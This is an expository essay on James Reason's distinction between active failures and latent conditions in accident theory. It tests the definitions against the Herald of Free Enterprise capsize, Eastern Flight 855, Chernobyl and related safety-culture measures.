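# Active Failures and Latent Conditions in Accident Theory

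## The ferry that sailed with its doors open, and two ways to explain it

Active failures and latent conditions are terms from accident theory, the study of how accidents happen where people run dangerous equipment, such as ships, aircraft, hospitals and power stations. The British psychologist James Reason drew the distinction in the late 1980s to describe how people contribute to these accidents. An active failure is, roughly, an error or a breach of the rules by someone at or near the controls, and it does harm at once. A latent condition is a weakness left by an earlier decision, often made by someone far from the scene, and it may cause no trouble for years until something else goes wrong. Investigators in aviation, shipping and medicine use both terms, and the loss of a British car ferry in 1987 helps show why they might need them.

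### The capsize at Zeebrugge

The Herald of Free Enterprise was a roll-on/roll-off ferry. Vehicles drove in through doors at one end and out through doors at the other, and no walls divided the long deck between them. Her owner, Townsend Car Ferries, traded as Townsend Thoresen and ran her between Dover and the Continent. On 6 March 1987, shortly after six in the evening Greenwich time, she left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with nearly 540 people on board and both her inner and outer bow doors wide open.

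The assistant bosun, a member of the deck crew, was supposed to close the bow doors, but he slept through the call to stations in his cabin. The chief officer was responsible for making sure the doors were shut. He also had to be on the bridge at departure, and he went there without checking that anyone was at the door controls. The master, Captain David Lewry, could not see the doors from where he stood. Under the ship's rules, he was to assume they were closed unless he heard otherwise, and no one told him they were open.

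The ship was also lying low at the bow. Her crew had taken water into a forward ballast tank to bring her down to the level of the loading ramp, and some of it was still there. As she left the harbour and gathered speed, the bow wave climbed to the open doorway and the sea came in over the vehicle deck. Loose water on a wide, undivided deck does far more damage than its weight suggests: as soon as the ship leans, the water runs to the low side and pushes her further over, and more water follows. She rolled onto her side within minutes. She came to rest in shallow water, without which the death toll would surely have been higher; rescuers saved about 350 people. The inquiry confirmed 188 deaths, and the official figure is now 193, as given in MAIB's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015). (The MAIB is the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, which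 the government set up in 1989, partly as a result of this accident.)

### What the inquiry found about the company

The government ordered a formal investigation under a judge, Mr Justice Sheen, who sat with four assessors and delivered his findings on 24 July 1987. That afternoon the transport secretary, Paul Channon, summarised them to the House of Commons. According to Hansard (1987), the record of parliamentary debates, the court found the master, the chief officer, the assistant bosun and the company "at all levels of management" jointly at fault for the capsize. It suspended the master's certificate for a year and the chief officer's for two.

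Much of the criticism of the company concerned time pressure. The ship carried one officer fewer than usual, so the chief officer had two jobs to do in different places just before sailing. In a 1986 memorandum reproduced in Sheen's report, the company's operations manager at Zeebrugge urged that officers be pressed to move faster and made clear that he wanted ships to leave 15 minutes early. Anyone who stayed below to watch the doors close would have delayed the ship.

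Responsibility for the doors was also unclear. Channon told the Commons that the company had failed to give clear orders about the officers' duties on the Zeebrugge run, and that this failure "contributed greatly to the cause of the disaster". The bosun, who was the assistant bosun's immediate superior, was the last man to leave the vehicle deck. He did not consider shutting the doors part of his job, and nobody had told him it was.

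The finding people remember best is that the company had turned down requests from its masters for indicator lights on the bridge to show whether the bow and stern doors were open or shut. When one such request went round the managers in 1985, one of them replied that the company already paid someone to close the doors. Sheen wrote that a "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. On the day of the report, Channon announced that he was starting consultations to make the lights, and television cameras on the car deck, compulsory on every roll-on/roll-off passenger ferry using British ports.

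Some of the faults the court found played no part in the capsize. Masters had complained of ships sailing with more passengers than permitted, but the Herald was within her limit that night. She was probably well over her permitted weight, and the court found that this was in no way a cause. Such faults are evidence of how Townsend ran its ships, but they do not explain why the Herald capsized. An inquiry that looks for bad management will usually find some that did not contribute to the accident.

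### The person approach and the system approach

These facts support two different explanations of the disaster. On the first, three men failed to do their jobs. One slept when he should have been at the doors, another did not check, and the third took a ship full of passengers to sea without knowing whether her bow was open. On the second, the company had arranged the work so that one man's absence could go unnoticed until the ship was out of the harbour, and it had dismissed a cheap remedy proposed by its own captains.

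Members of Parliament were arguing over the two accounts within minutes of Channon's statement. Peter Snape, for the opposition, called the suspension of the officers deplorable. They had worked to arrangements that management had condoned or approved, he said, and were "the victims of an incompetent safety management system". John Prescott complained that the government had acted against the crew while the company got off scot-free. Channon answered that the suspensions were the court's decision and none of his, and that in the court's opinion nobody had committed a statutory offence. (A manslaughter prosecution of the company came later, and failed.)

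Thirteen years later, Reason (2000) named the two accounts the person approach and the system approach in *Human error*, an article for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*. Somebody who takes the person approach looks for the cause of an accident in the forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or recklessness of the people nearest to it, and tries to make them behave better through discipline, retraining, warning posters and more written procedures. Somebody who takes the system approach expects even good people in good organisations to make errors, treats those errors as consequences of upstream conditions, and asks how and why the safeguards failed.

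Reason favoured the system approach but acknowledged the appeal of the person approach. He noted that blaming an individual is emotionally more satisfying than blaming an institution, that it suits managers to separate a worker's error from their own responsibility, and that in Britain it is also legally more convenient. None of this is evidence that the person approach is correct. The one serious argument he listed for it is that we regard people as free agents who can choose between safe and unsafe behaviour, and he accepted that some unsafe behaviour is egregious.

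As evidence against it, he reported that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance had been judged blameless. That figure comes from a single trade and depends on someone's judgement of what counts as blameless, so we can't assume it holds for ferries or hospitals. I think the argument from patterns is stronger.

 

Reason wrote that mishaps recur because the same circumstances provoke similar errors, whoever is on duty. Zeebrugge fits this rather well, since Snape told the Commons that the ferry had previously set out with her bow doors open. If so, replacing the assistant bosun would have left most of the danger in place.

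The company's arrangements cannot by themselves explain what happened on 6 March, because they were the same on every sailing and the doors were nearly always shut. The sleeping man explains why the ship was lost that evening, and the arrangements explain why one man asleep was enough to lose her. The two explanations are compatible, and the court in effect accepted both. The disagreement is over what to do next, since a regulator who believes only the first will suspend officers and one who believes the second will fit door indicator lights.

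### James Reason and the study of slips

Reason (1938–2025) was professor of psychology at the University of Manchester from 1977 to 2001. He began as a medical student, switched to psychology and wrote his thesis on motion sickness. As Larouzee and Le Coze retell it in *Good and bad reasons*, he was making tea one afternoon in the early 1970s when his cat began howling for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. The error interested him because it was so orderly. He was doing two similar jobs, each of which involved filling a container, and he had put the right spoonful into the wrong one. He started to keep a record of his own errors, enlisted his wife and his students, and in 1982 published a book on absent-mindedness with Klara Mycielska. The British Academy's *James Reason*, a memoir by colleagues, mentions similar errors, such as trying to open a friend's door with one's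 own key. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had made human error an urgent subject for industry, and a run of disasters followed in the 1980s, among them Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the Herald. The official reports on them dwelt more and more on organisations, and an operator's mistake came to look like a small part of the explanation. Reason's book *Human Error* (1990) brought together the study of everyday errors and the study of disasters, and the Zeebrugge capsize is among its case studies.

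From the everyday work he kept a classification of what he called unsafe acts, meaning the errors and rule violations of people at the front line. An error, in his definition, is a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome when chance is not to blame. It can fail in the doing or in the planning:

- A slip is an action that does not go as intended, usually in some routine that needs little attention. The cat food in the teapot is one.
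- A lapse is a failure of memory. A nurse who breaks off to answer the telephone and then forgets to give the second of two injections has had a lapse.
- A mistake is a fault in the plan itself. A doctor who misreads the symptoms and then treats the wrong illness, with perfect care, has made a mistake.
- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure, such as a delivery driver's speeding to make up lost time.

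Mistakes are harder to catch than slips. Somebody who finds cat food in the teapot knows at once that something is wrong, but a bad plan carried out properly feels the same as a good one to the person following it. Reason remarked, in a passage quoted in a Flight Safety Foundation review of his autobiography, that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and remain a matter of debate even after someone detects them. Violations differ from all three kinds of error because the person means to break the rule, though usually not to cause harm. Larouzee and Le Coze list habit, unsuitable equipment and conflicts between safety and production among the motives, and sabotage as the extreme case.

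### Systems and their defences

The other half of Reason's vocabulary describes what surrounds the person who errs. The ferry was part of a socio-technical system, a set of people, machines, procedures and organisations whose combined result depends on all of them and on how they fit together. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who worked with Reason, gave him a general description of such systems in five parts. In Townsend's case, the parts were the senior people who made policy and the designers of the ship; the managers of the departments ashore; the working conditions that these people created, such as the number of officers on board; the work of loading vehicles and sailing; and the defences.

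A defence is any safeguard between a hazard and the harm it could do. Some defences are engineered, like alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on procedures or on people, like a pilot or an anaesthetist. Hazardous industries generally use several layers because no single layer is perfect, an approach nuclear engineers call defence in depth. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a crewman forgets to close the doors once in a thousand sailings and the officer who checks him misses one in a thousand of those lapses. The ship then sails with its doors open once in a million sailings, but only if the two failures are independent. If both men are short of time for the same reason, this may happen far more often, and the second layer adds much less protection than the calculation suggests.

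On the Herald the steel doors were the barrier against the sea, and three human or procedural safeguards backed them up: the assistant bosun was to close them, the chief officer was to see that he did, and a rule required that the master be told of any problem. The master would hear nothing if all was well, but he would also hear nothing if nobody was there to notice a problem, so the bridge could not tell the two situations apart. An indicator light would have shown the difference whether or not anyone below was awake. The open vehicle deck behind the doors had nothing to hold the water once it was in, and the court recommended that the government examine what bulkheads across such decks would involve. Channon put another £1 million into research on the stability of these ferries.

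## What makes a failure active or latent

At Zeebrugge it seems natural to call the assistant bosun's sleep an active failure and the refusal to fit indicator lights a latent one. Failures in other accidents are harder to classify, because the distinction combines several ideas that usually but not always go together.

### The definitions of 1990

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, defined active failures as "those errors and violations having an immediate adverse effect". He generally associated them with front-line operators, such as control room staff, ships' crews, train drivers, signalmen, pilots and air traffic controllers.

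Latent failures, which Reason later renamed latent conditions, are decisions or actions whose harmful effects "may lie dormant for a long time". They become evident only when they combine with local triggers to breach the system's defences. A trigger may be an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system, so an accident can happen without any front-line error. Reason considered the defining feature of latent failures to be that they already existed "well before the onset of a recognizable accident sequence". He thought they were most likely to come from people who work far from the controls in time and space, namely designers, senior decision makers, regulators, managers and maintenance staff.

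There are three tests in this passage:

- Timing of the harm: did the failure do damage at once, or only later?
- Prior presence: was the weakness already in the system before anyone could have recognised that an accident was under way?
- Distance: how far from the hazard did the responsible person work?

Reason did not weight these criteria equally. The defining feature of a latent failure is that it was present in the system before the accident sequence began. The timing of the harm is part of both definitions. He describes distance from the front line only as a tendency, using the words "generally" and "most likely".

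Here is how the main causes of the Zeebrugge capsize come out.

| Cause | Who was responsible | In place before that evening? | When it did harm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant bosun slept through the call to close the doors | Deck crew | No | Within minutes of sailing | Active |
| Chief officer went to the bridge without checking the doors | Ship's officer | No | Within minutes of sailing | Active |
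| Managers turned down indicator lights for the doors | Managers ashore | Yes, from 1985 at the latest | When the doors stayed open and nobody noticed | Latent |
| Managers pressed officers to sail early | Managers ashore | Yes, from 1986 at the latest | When an officer skipped a check | Latent |
| Vehicle deck had no dividing walls | Designers | Yes, since the ship was built | When water came in | Latent |
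| Ship lay low at the bow | Crew, tide and port | The port's ramp was, the tide was not | When the bow wave reached the doorway | Local trigger |

All three tests give the same answer in each of the first five rows, which makes the distinction look simpler than it is. The last row is harder to classify. Reason counted the ship's nose-down position as a local trigger and attributed it to an unusually high tide combined with unsuitable docking facilities. The high tide was specific to that evening, but the ramp was the same on every call at the port, so part of the trigger was itself a latent condition.

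### The missing seals on Eastern Flight 855

On 5 May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines L-1011, a three-engine airliner, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. About twenty minutes after take-off, a warning light showed low oil pressure in one engine. The captain shut that engine down and turned back. Then the oil gauges for all three engines dropped to zero. The crew thought the instruments were faulty, since no L-1011 had ever lost the oil from all its engines at once. But the gauges were right, and the two remaining engines failed within five minutes of each other. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down. They landed at Miami on that engine, and nobody was hurt.

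The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traced the loss of oil to work done during the night. Each engine had a master chip detector, a magnetic probe in the oil line that catches metal particles, an early sign of wear. Two ring-shaped seals, or O-rings, keep the oil from escaping around it. Eastern's mechanics changed the detectors about every 22 flying hours, and their work card required new O-rings each time.

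The two mechanics on duty had never done so, because the detectors they collected from the foreman's office always had the rings on already. They signed for the step anyway. That night the cabinet in the office was empty. At about 1:30 a.m. one of them drew three detectors from the stockroom, which he had never done before. The detectors came in sealed packets tagged as serviceable, but had no O-rings. The mechanics fitted them in poor light, on two of the engines purely by feel. Then they turned each engine over for about ten seconds to look for leaks and saw none. The card did not say how long this check should last, and Eastern later found by experiment that a leak took about twenty seconds to show.

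This looks like an active failure if judged by distance, because the mechanics were working directly on the engines when they departed from a written procedure. It looks latent if judged by timing and prior presence, because nothing happened for roughly seven hours and the seals were missing before the pilots started the engines. Reason lists maintenance staff among the people likely to create latent failures, which makes sense if distance is measured from the flight but little sense if it is measured from the machine.

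Even so, the missing seals were not dormant in the way the missing indicator lights were. A ship without lights could sail safely for years, and nearly always did, but an engine without O-rings starts to lose oil as soon as it runs. Any flight of that length would have been in trouble, even with no further mistake or unusual event. If a trigger has to be something out of the ordinary, as Reason's examples suggest, the missing seals had no trigger.

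The older weaknesses in Eastern's arrangements fit the definition better. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) looked for latent failures in the case. Whoever normally fitted the O-rings did not initial the card, so in effect nobody was responsible for verifying them. The stockroom's detectors came without rings, and nobody knew how long to run an engine to test the seals. The researchers identified the need to go to the stockroom as the trigger.

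These weaknesses had persisted through routine work in which, by Eastern's estimate, its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981. There had also been warnings. Twelve earlier incidents had involved faulty seals or badly fitted or missing detectors, though none had affected more than one engine. After the airline revised the work card in December 1981, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, attributed each further incident to the individual mechanic and asked for no more changes to the card.

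Calling a failure latent doesn't settle whether the person responsible was at fault. The NTSB said that the mechanics' working conditions might explain what they did but did not excuse it, and its finding of probable cause named them along with their supervisors and Eastern's management.

### The safety systems at Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of one of its turbine generators. The operators had switched off safety systems beforehand, and at a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet scientists blamed them almost entirely. One of the scientists told reporters that the designer's only guilt was not foreseeing the "awkward and silly acts of the operators" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Reason (1990) was kinder, pointing out that the test plan itself required the emergency cooling system to be off and that operators often disable defences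 for reasons that seem sensible at the time. He still wrote that they had then stripped the reactor of its remaining defences.

New information from Soviet investigators led the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers to correct their 1986 report. Their correction, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), reviewed the disabled systems one at a time.

The operators blocked the emergency cooling at two in the afternoon on 25 April, with the chief engineer's authorisation, and the plant ran at half power without it for about eleven hours. The operators were front-line staff, but the block had no immediate effect and was in place long before the explosion, so it is a latent condition by the criterion of prior presence. But the advisers concluded that it did not affect the accident, so it explains the explosion no better than Townsend's overloading explains the capsize.

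At 00:43 on 26 April, about forty minutes before the explosion, the operators blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down automatically when both turbines stopped. Normal procedures required them to block it at low power. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers believed that the signal would have saved the reactor. By 1992 they thought it might well have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner, because the shutdown was dangerous.

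The reason was the design of the control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to slow the reaction. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. If a rod was all the way out when the shutdown began, the graphite moved down first and pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so the reaction in the lower core briefly sped up. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered this in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised to correct it, but never did. The flaw was latent by all three tests, since the designers were far away, the flaw was years old, and it did no harm until operators had pulled the rods fully out and then tried to shut the reactor down.

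At Chernobyl, the operators had pulled out nearly all the control rods. By 01:00, some twenty minutes before the test, fewer rods were effectively in the core than the rules required. Whether this was an active failure or a latent one depends on when the accident began. If it began with the test at 01:23, the rods were already out, but only by about twenty minutes, and a latent failure is supposed to be in place well before the accident. If it began at 00:28, when the reactor's power dropped almost to nothing and the operators struggled to bring it back up, then withdrawing the rods was part of the accident.

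The operators probably did not know how few rods they had left, so Reason's word "recognizable" may not settle the matter. The equipment that calculated the number was about fifty metres from the control console and took ten to fifteen minutes each time. The advisers shifted the emphasis of their findings towards the design, but still considered critical actions of the operators "most ill judged".

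### Prior presence as the deciding test

Distance also fails as a test in the opposite case, when someone remote makes an error that takes effect at once. Suppose an engineer at head office sends a wrong setting over a network to a running chemical plant, and a valve that should stay shut opens within seconds. The engineer is a designer, many miles from the hazard, but the error was never dormant, so it would be odd to call it latent.

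The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 comes close to a real example. Woods and colleagues treated the weak design of the seals in its booster rockets as the latent failure and the managers' decision to launch in cold weather as what activated it. Reason gave the cold itself as the local trigger. Either way, the managers made their decision only a day before the shuttle broke up, however far they were from the launch pad.

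The timing of the harm is a better guide than distance, but it can also mislead. If a nurse injects ten times the right dose of a drug that damages the kidneys over several weeks, the injury appears late. The injection is still an active failure, as most people would say, because it started the harm without any further trigger.

That leaves Reason's own two criteria. On this reading, a failure is latent if it left a weakness in the system before the accident sequence began and that weakness needed some further event to cause harm. Eastern's unclear work card clearly meets both criteria. The missing O-rings meet the first but barely meet the second, if at all.

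The drawback of this reading is that the label depends on where an investigator starts the sequence. In an account of Flight 855 that begins with the first oil warning, the mechanics' omission is already in the system, but in one that begins in the stockroom at half past one, it is among the first events. The facts about the mechanics and the seals are the same in both. It helps to distinguish an act from the condition it leaves behind, and Woods and colleagues noted in passing that latent failures are, strictly speaking, conditions. The mechanics made an error at a particular moment, and the resulting state of the engines lasted until somebody started them.

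### The sharp end and the blunt end

Safety researchers often make a related distinction between people at the sharp end and people at the blunt end. Cook and Woods (1994) took these terms from Reason in *Operating at the Sharp End*, a chapter about errors in anaesthesia. Practitioners at the sharp end deal directly with the hazardous process, as pilots, surgeons, nurses and power plant operators do. People at the blunt end affect safety through the resources they give practitioners and the constraints they put on them. In medicine, people at the blunt end include hospital administrators, nursing managers, regulators and insurance companies.

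Sharp and blunt describe a person's position, while active and latent describe a failure. The two pairs largely overlap because managers mostly handle things that last, such as budgets, rosters and equipment, while operators mostly handle immediate events. But the Chernobyl operators, at the sharp end, created a latent condition when they left a reactor without emergency cooling for eleven hours, and the decision to launch Challenger was an active failure by managers at the blunt end. Anyone who treats the two pairs as synonyms will look for latent conditions only among managers and miss those that front-line staff create for each other.

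A person's position is not always obvious either. Woods and colleagues, following Reason, grouped maintainers with managers and designers as people generally far removed from accidents. A few pages later, they described the mechanics in the Flight 855 case as people at the sharp end. Both descriptions are reasonable. The mechanics were close to the engine but far from the flight, so whether they were at the sharp end depends on which process is treated as the hazardous one.

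### The figures from the nuclear industry

Reason also cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, of 180 reports of significant events received in 1983 and 1984. The institute found 387 root causes and classed 52% of them as human performance problems, 33% as design deficiencies, 7% as manufacturing deficiencies, 3% as external and 5% as other or unknown. Reason concluded that at least 92% of the causes were man-made and that operators had initiated only about 8%. He wrote that most came from maintenance or from fallible decisions by managers and organisations.

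The 92% is the sum of human performance, design and manufacturing. Reason did not explain the 8%, but the institute had also divided the human performance problems into subcategories:

- inadequate written procedures or documents, 43%
- gaps in what staff knew or had learned in training, 18%
- staff not following procedures, 16%
- poor planning or scheduling of work, 10%
- miscommunication, 6%
- weak supervision, 3%
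- faults of policy, 2%
- anything else, 2%

Sixteen per cent of 52% is 8.3%. So it looks as if Reason counted failures to follow procedures against the operators and nothing else. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since he did not say so. (The causes left over from the 92% also come to 8%, but those are the external and unknown ones.)

If the inference is right, the figure could easily have been different. Counting lack of knowledge against the operators would bring their share to nearly 18%, and adding miscommunication would bring it to nearly 21%. Reason would presumably have answered that operators often lack knowledge because their training department is poor. But maintenance staff also fail to follow procedures, as they did in Miami, so some of the 8% may not belong to operators. The institute's list has no category for maintenance, so the percentages don't show how much of the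 rest came from there. For evidence on this, Reason cited two other studies, which found that maintenance errors played a major role in nuclear plant events and that simple omissions, such as leaving off an O-ring, were the most common kind of human problem.

The 8% also looks strange beside the figures that Cook and Woods collected from other fields. Surveys attributed between 70% and 82% of anaesthetic incidents to the human element, and more than 70% of aviation incidents to crew error. Nuclear plants differ from operating theatres, but the method of counting matters too. The surveys counted incidents, while Reason counted causes, of which there were a little over two per event. Eight per cent of his 387 causes is about 31, and if each belonged to a different event, operators contributed to 17% of the events.

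Besides, the share of causes begun by operators measures distance, whereas Reason's argument needs evidence that causes were already present. In the same data, designs (33%), manufactured parts (7%) and written procedures (43% of 52%) together make up about 62% of the root causes, and all three normally exist before the event that exposes their faults. This estimate is rough and depends on what the institute's analysts counted as a root cause, but it supports Reason better than his own 8% does.

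A count of causes supports only part of Reason's argument. He wrote of a growing awareness among specialists that finding and fixing latent failures would do more for safety than trying to reduce active ones. A count can't establish that, because a common cause may be expensive to remove and a rare one cheap. Testing it would require comparing plants that spent their money on better designs and procedures with plants that spent it on their operators.

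## The medical metaphors: resident pathogens and vulnerable system syndrome

Reason compared a latent failure to a resident pathogen, an agent of disease that lives in a body without making it ill. The chickenpox virus, for example, stays in the nerves after the childhood illness and may return decades later as shingles, often when age or another illness has weakened the person's immunity. Larouzee and Le Coze trace the metaphor to Reason's two years as a medical student.

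In his 1990 paper, Reason wrote that latent failures combine with local triggers much as pathogens combine with stress or toxic substances to cause disease. He also likened accidents to cancer and heart disease, which have several causes. The two comparisons differ because most heart disease comes from risk factors such as smoking and high blood pressure, each of which makes a heart attack more likely, rather than from a dormant microbe. A doctor can sometimes kill a microbe, but usually has to monitor blood pressure for the rest of the patient's life.

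### Turner's incubation period

Larouzee and Le Coze think Reason may also have borrowed from Barry Turner, a British sociologist who published *Man-made Disasters* in 1978. Turner argued that a disaster starts long before the event people remember, with what he called an incubation period. During this period, things happen that contradict an organisation's beliefs about its hazards, but people fail to notice them or explain them away. The period ends with an event that nobody can explain away. Reason met one of Turner's collaborators, the psychologist Nick Pidgeon, in the 1980s, so the influence is plausible but unproven.

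Turner's incubation period would direct an inspector to a stretch of time and the mistaken beliefs people held during it, and Reason's pathogens to separate weaknesses that somebody could list. If the Herald had sailed with her bow doors open before, as Snape told the Commons, those harmless sailings belong to the incubation period, because they should have shaken the company's belief that paying a man to close the doors was enough. The missing indicator lights are a pathogen in Reason's sense, and an inspector could find them more easily than a mistaken belief, especially one the inspector shared.

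### The five assumptions

Reason drew five assumptions from the metaphor. None of them is a definition, though half of one comes close.

1. *The more pathogens a system contains, the more likely an accident is.* This is an empirical claim, since somebody could in principle count the pathogens in a hundred plants and compare their accident records. They would first need a rule for counting. The missing lights on the Herald could be one pathogen, or two because she had doors at both ends, or several if each refusal by a manager counts. Reason gave no weights either, so a grave weakness counts for no more than a trivial one.
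2. *Complex, tightly coupled and opaque systems contain more pathogens, but simpler systems need fewer of them to have an accident.* (Tight coupling is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for parts so closely linked that trouble in one quickly spreads to others.) The first half is an empirical claim. The second is nearly true by definition, because a system with fewer defences has fewer that must fail. Taken together, they leave open which kind of system is safer.
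3. *The higher a person's position, the greater the opportunity to create pathogens.* This too is an empirical claim, and a believable one, since a head-office decision about crew numbers affects every ship while a bosun's habits affect one. But opportunity is not the same as output, and a safety manager would want to know how many pathogens senior people actually create.
4. *Nobody can foresee all the local triggers, but people with enough access and knowledge can assess the pathogens.* The practical value of the metaphor depends on this empirical claim. Zeebrugge supports it up to a point. Nobody could have predicted that the assistant bosun would sleep through the call on 6 March, but the ships' masters had pointed out the need for lights well before then. The proviso about access and knowledge makes the claim hard to refute, however, because its defenders can blame any missed pathogen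 on too little of either.
5. *Safety specialists would do better to look for latent failures than to concentrate on preventing active ones.* This is advice. Reason wrote that it follows from the others, but like his nuclear figures they leave out what each kind of prevention costs.

Reason called the resident pathogen metaphor "far from being a workable theory" and its terms "unacceptably vague". He also saw an awkward resemblance to accident proneness, an older theory that researchers had largely abandoned.

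### What went wrong with accident proneness

Accident proneness was the idea that some people are naturally more likely than others to have accidents. Larouzee and Le Coze trace it to work by Greenwood and Woods in 1919. If the theory were right, an employer could identify accident-prone workers and keep them away from the machines.

Some people will have several accidents even when everyone runs the same risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 equally careful workers have 500 accidents in a year. By chance alone, about 607 of them will have none and about 303 will have one each. The remaining 90 will have two or more, and will account for about 197 accidents, or nearly 40% of the total. Removing these 90 people would not cut the next year's accidents by 40%, because they can expect only about 45 accidents that year, the same as any other 90 workers. Most of the people who have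 two or more accidents that year will be different people.

Reason similarly described unequal liability to accidents as a "club" whose membership changed rapidly, and reported that attempts to identify a clearly defined accident-prone personality had found very little. Chance is one reason for the turnover. Temporary circumstances are probably another, since a worker who is new to the job or short of sleep may be at higher risk for a while. A list of the people who had accidents last year is therefore a poor guide to who will have them next year, though this does not prove that everybody is equally liable.

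Reason thought the pathogen metaphor would fail in a similar way if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect, for one set of accident circumstances in one system. To avoid that, researchers would have to establish general indicators of a system's health, comparable to blood pressure or a white cell count, and show that these were clearly connected with accidents across many kinds of system.

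No number of accident reports can meet this test, because inquiries study organisations that have had accidents. Larouzee and Le Coze also report Reason's observation that the deeper an investigation goes, the more it focuses on latent factors. A judge who spent months on the files of a ferry company with a clean record might have found as much wrong as Sheen found at Townsend.

Resident pathogens may predict accidents better than accident proneness does because they can last longer. A worker's tiredness passes, but a ship without indicator lights stays without them until somebody fits them. If dangerous companies stay dangerous for longer than unlucky workers stay unlucky, inspectors could find the problems before an accident.

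### Vulnerable system syndrome

Reason later took a second metaphor from medicine, this time for readers who worked in it. In *Diagnosing "vulnerable system syndrome"* (2001), Reason, Carthey and de Leval described a group of organisational faults that they believed made accidents more likely. A syndrome in medicine is a set of symptoms that tend to occur together. The three elements of theirs were blame, denial and the single-minded pursuit of the wrong kind of excellence.

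Blame here means blaming the individuals nearest to the harm. The paper repeated the motives that Reason had given doctors a year earlier and added others, including the fundamental attribution error, in which we put other people's mistakes down to character and our own down to circumstances. We also tend to assume that bad things happen to bad people and that the outcome was easy to foresee. The last person to touch the equipment is also the easiest cause to find.

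To explain denial, the three researchers relied on the American social scientist Ron Westrum, who classified organisations by how they handle safety information. Pathological organisations silence or discredit the people who bring it. Bureaucratic ones, which the researchers took to be the large majority, accept it but treat each problem as a local matter. Generative ones encourage staff to take problems to senior managers, and they change the whole system in response. The FAA was bureaucratic in this sense when it blamed one incident after another at Eastern Air Lines on the mechanic concerned.

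The wrong kind of excellence is success on a measure that has little to do with the danger. Many companies in hazardous industries judge their safety by how often injuries keep people off work, which is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Hospital managers similarly watch waiting times and bed occupancy.

The paper showed how the three fit together with a story about a nurse who gave a fatal overdose of morphine. The hospital had two similar syringe pumps, one set in millimetres per hour and the other in millimetres per day, so the same number made the first run 24 times as fast as the second. The nurse used the method for one on the other. Staff had recently caught two similar errors in time. The chief pharmacist and two consultants had then asked for a single standard pump, but managers refused because the cost would have made them miss their financial targets. They retrained the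 nurses involved instead, and did the same after the death. All three errors happened on understaffed shifts.

In this story each fault helps the others persist. Because the managers blamed the nurses, they never looked into the pumps or the staffing. Once they had dealt with the nurses, they believed the hospital was safe and regarded anyone who disagreed as a troublemaker. That belief left them free to concentrate on the financial targets, which then gave them a reason not to replace the pumps, so the next tired nurse would face the same trap. The paper's remedy is what organisational theorists call double-loop learning. Single-loop learning corrects the person who erred, whereas double-loop learning also questions the assumptions and arrangements that led to the error. Here that would have meant asking why the hospital owned two kinds of pump.

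The overdose was real, but the researchers made up the hospital's response to it. The story therefore illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence for it. They had better evidence that the same conditions keep leading different people into error. Since 1975, there had been 13 fatal incidents in which staff injected a drug into the spinal canal. Analysis of these had found common factors, including how drugs travelled from pharmacy to ward, junior doctors' poor training, and the design and labelling of syringes.

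Showing that blame, denial and bad targets form a syndrome would require evidence that they occur together more often than chance would produce, and more often in organisations that go on to have accidents. The paper relied on analyses of disasters, which have the same weakness here as they do for pathogens. Its authors also knew of no organisation in hazardous work that was free of the syndrome. If every organisation has it to some degree, an investigator learns little from finding it after a disaster until there is a way to measure how much is too much.

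People can also report a danger without anything changing. Before the Chernobyl disaster, the chief design engineer had told other plants about the flaw in the control rods, but it was not repaired. Reason (2000) therefore goes too far in blaming the disaster partly on the complete absence of a reporting culture in the Soviet Union.

### A checklist for hospitals

Carthey, de Leval and Reason had already offered hospitals a way to measure their resistance to accidents. *Institutional resilience in healthcare systems* (Carthey, 2001) listed 20 desirable features and gave an institution one point for each it definitely had, half a point for each that was doubtful and nothing for each it lacked. The items combined three qualities (commitment to safety, technical competence and awareness of danger) with four places where they might show (principles, policies, procedures and practices). Carthey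 and colleagues warned that hospitals with high scores can still have accidents, and admitted that the list was "not a tried and tested measure".

The scoring shows how much was guesswork. Under the hospital scheme, 16 to 20 points is probably too good to be true, 8 to 15 means moderate to high resistance, and anything under 5 suggests vulnerability, so a hospital with 6 points falls into no band. The *Checklist for Assessing Institutional Resilience Against Accidents* (2007), in the Operator's Guide to Human Factors in Aviation, is a version for airlines with different bands. An airline with 8 points has "a long way to go", while a hospital with 8 has moderate to high resistance.

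Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, still distributes the list. Its *Score your safety culture* (2025) keeps only the first 13 items, but the scoring bands still go up to 20, so a company with a perfect score of 13 is rated only "in good shape". The seven missing items include those on trust, blame (the first element of vulnerable system syndrome) and the encouragement of reporting.

The closest thing to a validation of the checklist is *Assessing Institutional Resilience* (Wood, Dannatt and Marshall, 2006), which used it as a framework for interviews with 32 senior managers from about a dozen airlines in Asia and the Pacific. The managers gave much the same answers to several items, such as those on reviewing past events and on sampling the organisation's "vital signs". They had little to say about others, including whether a safety post helps a career. They also raised matters that the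 checklist leaves out, such as how strictly an airline keeps to its own standards when it is short of staff. The researchers concluded that the checklist had limited value to airlines as a measure of resilience.

Overlapping items are a defect in a score that adds them up, because the same strength earns points twice. But Wood and colleagues studied managers' opinions and did not compare scores with accident records, so their study can't show whether airlines with low scores have more accidents. Reason's 1990 test requires that comparison.

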